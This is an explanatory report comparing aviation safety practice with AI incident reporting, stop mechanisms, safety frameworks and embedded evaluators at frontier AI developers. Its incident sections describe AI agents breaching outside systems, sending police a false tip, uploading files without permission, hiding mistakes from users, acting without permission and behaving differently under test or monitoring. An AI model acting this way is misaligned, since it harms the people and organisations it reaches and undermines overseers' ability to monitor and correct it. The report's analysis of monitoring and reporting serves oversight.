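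"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An agent that goes wrong by itself has a different problem from one that was tricked, but a developer may not know which happened until it investigates. SAFE's draft handles this better because it says that intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable".

Under the practices, a developer should respond to an incident by preserving the model and its logs, shutting down the agents involved, and checking that its controls work before restarting. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behavior or make it harder to detect next time. The developer should tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet its legal duties, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to centers at NIST and the NSA.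 According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the developer should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

NIST still plans to update its general guide to incident response, set up a group to exchange lessons, and study what information AI incident reports need, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

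### The schemes beside ASRS

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives | Protection | Who analyzes | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | NASA | Names removed; FAA penalty waived for inadvertent violations | NASA's analysts | A selection of anonymous reports |
| SAFE draft | Member organizations | The exchange | Confidentiality, but no formal safe harbor | The exchange | Preliminary reports where appropriate; recommended controls |
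| California's SB 53 | Developers | A state emergency agency | Exemption from public-records requests | The developer and the agency | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Confidentiality, but no immunity | The developer and the AI Office | No routine publication |
| OpenAI's framework | Researchers | Senior leaders at OpenAI | Company policy | OpenAI | Reports that OpenAI selects |
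| Federal practices | Developers | Centers at NIST and the NSA | No immunity | The developer, preferably with outside auditors | Details where appropriate |

None of the AI schemes has individuals report to an outside body that has no power to punish and no commercial interest. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who reported his own airspace violation, made part of this criticism of SAFE in his CircleID article, pointing out that the draft has no public institution in NASA's role and admits governments only as observers without control. He wanted international bodies to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but not to have a veto or access to confidential reports. He also proposed keeping the reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone.

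His proposal for publication is convincing because people outside the alliance also build and run AI agents. In the United States, NIST would be a more natural counterpart to NASA than an industry alliance, since it writes standards and does not punish companies. But developers may trust NIST less if they expect the White House or the NSA to see their reports.

### How long disclosure took

The incidents of 2026 show how reporting worked in practice:

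| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models get into three organizations' systems | From April | July | July 30 |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | By October | October |
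| An OpenAI model uploads a file without permission | October 2025 | Apparently May 25, 2026 | September 16, 2026 |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's three breaches went back to April. The October and May dates for the uploaded file come from different news reports that seem to describe the same case.

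The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, told the police nine days after that, and published a report on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

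If SAFE had applied and its deadlines ran from discovery, Anthropic would have had to report to the exchange by Friday, October 2, and publish a preliminary report by October 28. It told the police after the first date but published its report well before the second. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before anyone at the company noticed, which made up most of the delay. California's 15-day deadline also runs from discovery. The FAA's rule for pilots is stricter because its ten days run from the violation or from when the pilot knew or should have known about it. A similar rule for developers would give them a reason to check their logs, though someone would have to decide how soon a company should have known.

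Anthropic also had no clear duty to report the tip under any of these written schemes. The police found no unauthorized access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, so SAFE's draft might not have required a report. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms, so it is debatable whether the model broke a limit under the federal definition. OpenAI's criteria fit better, but they apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the tip anyway, since a less willing company could have kept quiet.

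Developers often found these events only because they went looking. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and discovered the three breaches. That is about one in 47,000 runs. ASRS cannot produce such a rate because nobody knows how many flights had a problem that the pilots did not report. But Anthropic's review covered cybersecurity tests and looked for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. The false tip came from a different kind of test, twelve days before Anthropic announced the results, and stayed hidden for two more months.

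Members of Congress have asked whether anyone could have noticed the three breaches sooner. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether staff at Anthropic or its testing partner saw anything unusual before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic had not addressed this question in its previous answer.

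The total number of incidents is uncertain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but by his own tally the real number is more than 80. He also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another. His company sells protection against such incidents, so he has an interest in a high count. The jump in disclosures after July does not show that agents became less safe, since the companies had just started searching. OpenAI warns that its six reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

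### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September, recommends seven changes to the reporting laws. Most of them address a weakness that these cases exposed:

1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Breaches make headlines, whereas nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.
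2. **Cover training, testing and internal use.** All the events in the table above happened before or outside the ordinary use of a product by customers.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** The investigations of the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited, and GovAI says they left important questions open.
4. **Make it easier to tell which agent did something.** The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own system but did not know that an AI model had written it.
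5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** Investigators cannot reconstruct a run whose logs no longer exist.
6. **Test a safe harbor.** GovAI proposes a pilot program to encourage early, candid reports.
7. **Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons.** The Washington controllers' proposal to move the helicopter route failed for lack of such follow-up.

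The requirement to keep data probably matters most, because an independent investigation or a later search for missed incidents depends on it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* also gives a technical reason to keep data. An AI system may behave differently when someone repeats the same test, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. The near-miss rule will be the hardest to write, for the same reason the federal definition is hard to apply.

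### The dispute over a safe harbor

Aviation's history gives developers a fair argument for protection. When the FAA withdrew immunity from its near-collision program, reports fell so far that the agency ended the program. Hoefer adds that a candid AI incident report would state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

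The National Law Review article notes that the federal practices do not address legal privilege, and suggests that companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve whatever protection exists. This is ordinary legal advice, but other developers may never see findings that a company treats as privileged.

In a reader comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores thought lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get for reporting errors, especially after a summer of containment failures. There is good reason for that reluctance. A pilot who reports an error avoids a personal penalty for one mistake, and usually already had good reason to avoid the mistake because he was aboard. If a large company could escape liability by filing a report, the people it harmed would bear the cost, and the company would have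 less reason to spend money on prevention.

But pilots get much less protection than that, because the ASRS waiver covers only FAA penalties and victims can still sue. If the same five-year bar on repeat violators applied to AI developers, a developer with several incidents a year would soon lose its protection. Its incidents also might not count as inadvertent, because a company chooses how to set up its tests, and under the *Ferguson* ruling a purposeful choice is not inadvertent.

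Reynard's idea of use immunity could be adapted for companies. A regulator could not use a prompt report of a near miss as evidence against the developer, but could still act on anything it learned in another way. Victims could still sue over real harm, and late reports would get no protection. This would meet most of the objection about liability, but it would not settle the problem in the Lexington case, where families wanted a court to see an airline's earlier reports. If an AI developer reports a near miss in March and somebody is hurt in June, the report could become the best evidence that the developer knew of a danger. Lawmakers would have to choose between giving victims that evidence and encouraging developers to report candidly. Nobody yet knows how much protection a company needs before it becomes candid, so a pilot program, as GovAI suggests, makes more sense than permanent protection.

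### What outsiders can see

Flores also objected that air traffic controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, while people who oversee AI depend on what developers volunteer. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina answered that it would at least provide a common record where none exists.

Outsiders caught several of the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Reuters uncovered the German wiki episode. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents using an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organizations during one of its tests, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. But outsiders can't notice most near misses, because they leave no trace outside the developer.

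Aviation is less different in this respect than Flores suggests, because the FAA also learned of most events in the Air Charter Safety Foundation's program only through reports. Pilots report such events partly because they are protected and partly because they can rarely be sure that nobody saw. Accascina, for example, had to assume that a controller might have seen him clip the corner of the airspace. An AI developer has much less reason to worry that someone else noticed an incident, because it usually holds the only complete record.

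Some of GovAI's proposals would make it riskier to conceal incidents. If agents had carried reliable identification, the Philadelphia police could have traced the tip themselves in July. The Mitiga executive recommends that organizations keep their own logs of agents' activity in their systems, where the agents can't reach them, and treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Like radar in aviation, these logs would help expose unreported incidents, but only to organizations that know what to look for.

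Even the developer may not know exactly what happened, and if it relies on its model's own explanation, it could file an inaccurate report in good faith. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The cases OpenAI disclosed in September included models leaving themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users. Under the federal practices, developers should therefore keep agents away from the monitoring logs and have both people and models from a different family check the key facts.

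## Speaking up, hazard control and outside checks at AI developers

Incident reports help after something has gone wrong. A co-pilot can act sooner by calling for a go-around, which aborts the landing, and frontier AI developers need people who can similarly call for a halt to a training run or a release. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced rules for stopping work, judging risks and giving outside evaluators access, but outsiders had checked only parts of them.

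### Who can stop a training run

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set a time limit for dealing with alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that software monitors what the models do, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

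Airlines have a rule similar to OpenAI's for unstable approaches. Under both rules, people stop unless they can show it is safe to continue, so a nervous junior employee does not have to prove danger. But airline crews rarely follow theirs. OpenAI's rule is stated policy, and the share of unresolved alerts that end in a pause would be better evidence of how it works in practice.

By November, OpenAI also had a central switch called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Control Room must authorize each research job before its model can produce output, and a job stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Another model monitors every frontier training run and can trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, models used in frontier research stop too. OpenAI says its monitor caught the September incident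 in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

### A junior researcher's challenge

A switch does not help if nobody feels able to use it. Suppose a researcher in her first year is reading logs from a training run in which AI agents practice coding without internet access. In 3 of 4,000 logs, an agent quotes a web page that was published after the run began. The senior scientist in charge needs the run to finish by Friday for a planned release.

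She could use the four steps that pilots learn. She first probes: "Should these agents be able to see today's news?" He says it is probably an old copy in the test data. She alerts him to the problem and what it could lead to: "The page is newer than the run, so an agent has found a way out. It could be in someone else's system." He promises to look on Friday. She then challenges him directly: "Containment has failed. Please pause the run now." If he refuses, she takes the emergency step and stops the run herself, or has the safety team on duty do it.

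She has more time than a co-pilot, perhaps a few minutes for each step, although an escaped agent can do damage in those minutes. A mistaken stop also loses fairly little work if the team can restart from a saved copy of the model. But the last step works only if everyone has accepted it in advance. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, teams make the decision, and a team can have its own authority gradient. The company would need to let any member stop a run over a senior colleague's objection, and promise not to punish anyone for a stop that proves unnecessary.

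When pilots brief an approach, they agree on what would make them abandon it. A team planning a release has more time to prepare and can agree weeks ahead on which results would make it cancel. In September, OpenAI canceled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which the company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

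This is an encouraging example of staff stopping a release, though the account comes from OpenAI. The decision was also relatively easy, because the model would have served users badly and its predecessor was less than a month old. Stopping the release of a dangerous model that customers strongly wanted would be harder.

### Protection for people who object

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*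 (2026), he says he was told verbally, without any details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since someone working with an outside investigator can share too much, and a just culture allows punishment for deliberate violations. But the company judged the case alone, and its remaining staff can't tell what was allowed. A committee like the one in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) would have given someone the researchers trusted a part in the decision. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. That could happen even if the firings were justified.

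Earlier departures also give staff reason to wonder how OpenAI treats dissent. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control future AI systems. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up equity in the company to remain free to criticize it.

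The law protects some people who speak up. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The first-year researcher may not be covered, because her job is training models and she cannot yet know whether the escape is catastrophic. Covered staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The evaluator METR is not on this list, so the law may not protect an employee who reports to it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive also covers people who report breaches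 of the AI Act.

A federal bill would protect more people. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

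### Safety frameworks and the four SMS components

Frontier AI developers publish frameworks that partly overlap with an airline's safety management system (SMS). Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the original idea was to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not to release a model that crossed a threshold until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies it compared all included conditions for halting development and deployment.

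| SMS component | Closest practice at AI developers | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Published frameworks; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | The text, but the companies can rewrite it |
| Risk management | Capability thresholds and safety cases | Mylius found no systematic search for hazards in the frameworks |
| Safety assurance | Monitoring, attempts to defeat safeguards, and Anthropic's risk reports | METR reviewed some of Anthropic's reports and took part in one stress test of OpenAI's monitors |
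| Safety promotion | Published incident reports; Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Mostly stated policy |

Airline rules require an accountable executive who controls both the operation and its budget. OpenAI spreads responsibility more widely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the advisory group's leadership rotated yearly and that several teams shared the preparedness work. Rotation brings in fresh views, but it makes it harder to tell who must fund repairs to a safeguard.

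Capability thresholds also differ from an airline's risk process because they are based on what a model could do, rather than on what could go wrong in the operation. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, came from a test with loosely worded limits, a hazard that a threshold for biological weapons would not have revealed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring one earlier, before it trains a new model. The people who want to proceed have to make the case, and reviewers can look for its weakest part. In November, for example, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it,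 that the models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

The fourth claim could be wrong in much the same way as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, an assumption the company had not tested realistically. OpenAI itself says its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Korbak says he had warned about this for months, and he believes he lost his job because of the warnings.

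Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried a more systematic way to find such weaknesses. The published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for identifying hazards. Aviation engineers already use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
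2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Ask of each control whether it would be dangerous if someone left it out, used it wrongly, used it at the wrong time or applied it for the wrong duration.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. The sketch concerned a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal secret code. One control was a security team's power to shut the agent down. Using STPA to examine the timing of that shutdown, Mylius developed a scenario in which the team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown so that urgent research can finish. The team convinces itself that extra monitoring is enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders. The delay then becomes a precedent for the next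 incident.

This scenario is hypothetical, so it cannot show how often AI companies delay a shutdown. It does show how the method can find a problem with authority that tests of a model would miss. The comparison with the original sketch is unfair because the sketch did not try to cover every hazard, and Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed the problem. He cites a Google trial in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four earlier major incidents. That suggests the method takes a manageable amount of work, although it is easier to recognize an important defect after it has caused an incident.

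Karnofsky (2024) defends the looser approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, arguing that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments, try them and revise them quickly. He suggests judging a framework by how often the company updates it and whether the company resolves the open questions it lists. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was replacing its framework, which partly dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

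A developer can also drop an inconvenient promise when it revises its safety framework. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define the safeguards for one risk level before any of its models reached the level below. By May 2025, when a model reached that lower level, Anthropic had dropped the commitment. It said the old policy was outdated, which may well be true. But AI developers can rewrite their own frameworks, whereas an airline cannot rewrite the rule that requires its SMS.

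METR's reviews are the best outside evidence so far on safety assurance. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. For another review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal critique, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These reviews can test whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions, but they reveal less about whether staff follow the company's safety procedures day to day.

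### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to fill that gap. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that Anthropic defines embedded evaluation as work by independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

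Boeing's authorized representatives also work inside the company they check. Anthropic's first two arrangements compare with theirs as follows:

| | Boeing's representatives | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Boeing | METR | Anthropic and Accenture |
| Who controls careers | Boeing managers | METR | Accenture |
| Who chooses them | Boeing, with FAA approval | Anthropic | Anthropic |
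| Who can end the work | Boeing or the FAA | Either party, since it is voluntary | Either party, subject to their contract |
| Main power | Refusing to approve a design or aircraft | Publishing findings | Testing models and safeguards |

No manager at Anthropic sets the pay of METR's six people or ranks them for layoffs, a protection that Boeing's representatives lacked. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the removed material. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic had earlier sought more control over what evaluators could publish.

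METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest because Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a business partner that planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude, as TechInformed reported. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments.

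Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison exaggerates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a government that can give orders. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six researchers are too few to audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They could still investigate one serious question well, but it would be a mistake to assume that whatever they had no time to read was safe.

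OpenAI's first agreements, signed on November 16, are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes their terms. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR is examining misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model with rewards. Transluce, an AI research organization, has six weeks to assess tests of the models' behavior and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

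The agreements contain some useful protections, such as barring OpenAI from demanding a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of embedding evaluators. The three fired researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

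*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make such reviewers more independent. Companies would disclose financial ties, auditors would wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and a separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It also defines four levels of confidence. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

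Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators cannot block a release, whereas Boeing's representatives can withhold an approval. Amodei has called for a government agency that can block releases and named the FAA as a model, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, members of both parties in Congress supported mandatory risk frameworks for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Boeing's experience suggests that if Congress gives evaluators a veto, they should not work for the company whose product they can delay.

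### Why little might transfer

Aviation's methods work best on familiar hazards. Risk matrices are already unreliable for rare airline disasters, and for an AI system that might escape human control, the ratings would mostly be guesses.

AI research also has no equivalent of a normal flight. Observers in an airline cockpit can record an error because they know which checklist the crew should have run. A researcher trying a new training method may be doing something nobody has done before. If managers imposed detailed checklists on that work, staff would probably treat them as paperwork and learn to ignore them, including the few items that mattered.

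AI models sometimes behave differently under test, and some have hidden mistakes from users, whereas aircraft parts can't detect an inspection. A developer therefore has to treat its product partly as a possible adversary, which is closer to airport security than to airline safety. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a less obvious danger, which is that staff who have seen a system work well many times may keep approving its output without the time, evidence or authority to question it. The paper argues its case without measuring how often this happens, but pilots too have overtrusted reliable automation.

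The last difficulty is competition. OpenAI says that it lost ground by pausing its most capable models and that it did not know whether rivals held themselves to similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Airlines compete as well, but a US airline that cancels a flight for safety knows that the same federal rules bind its competitors. Anthropic also delayed training new advanced models by six weeks, so a company can slow down without such a rule. It is unclear whether it would do so for longer while a rival was catching up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, which might help if they accept its decisions.

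Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks of AI very small and that a responsible company can push its rivals to improve. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a discussion of Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to build more capable systems pushes rivals to race too, while its best practices remain inadequate. If thezvi is right, better safety management could make each company's work somewhat safer while the whole industry moved toward systems that nobody knew how to control.

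### What does not need settled procedures

These objections are stronger against risk matrices, checklists and certification than against reporting. The pilots who told NASA about glare from a solar power plant only had to notice something worrying and tell someone who could investigate. They were not reporting a broken procedure, and they didn't need to know how likely an accident was. Such reports may be even more valuable in a new field, where the experts have not yet listed the hazards.

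Just culture can also work without a detailed rulebook. Suppose a researcher leaves a network setting open and an agent uses it to reach the internet. If he passes Reason's substitution test, the company should fix the setting or the training instead of punishing him. If he instead switched off a monitor to meet a deadline after colleagues warned him not to, punishment might be fair. Managers can tell these cases apart without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, though they may find it harder to judge a researcher whose experiment has no precedent.

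Many specialists already supported the idea before the incidents of 2026. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the research institute GovAI in which 49 of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to the government and to each other. They also quote another writer who, borrowing from aviation, says near-miss reporting should be voluntary, confidential and easy, and should bring limited immunity from fines.

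People cannot report what an AI system has hidden from everyone, so a developer still needs monitors and people who try to defeat them. Hospitals found that reporting also achieves little if nobody has time to investigate. Aviation's technical methods can help AI developers, but they need adapting. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices found problems in machine-learning systems, but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain useful.

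Competition is also less of an obstacle to reporting than to pausing training. A company that lets staff report their mistakes without punishment does not have to stop training while its rivals continue. It may lose time later if a report reveals a serious problem, but it would then have a specific reason to stop.
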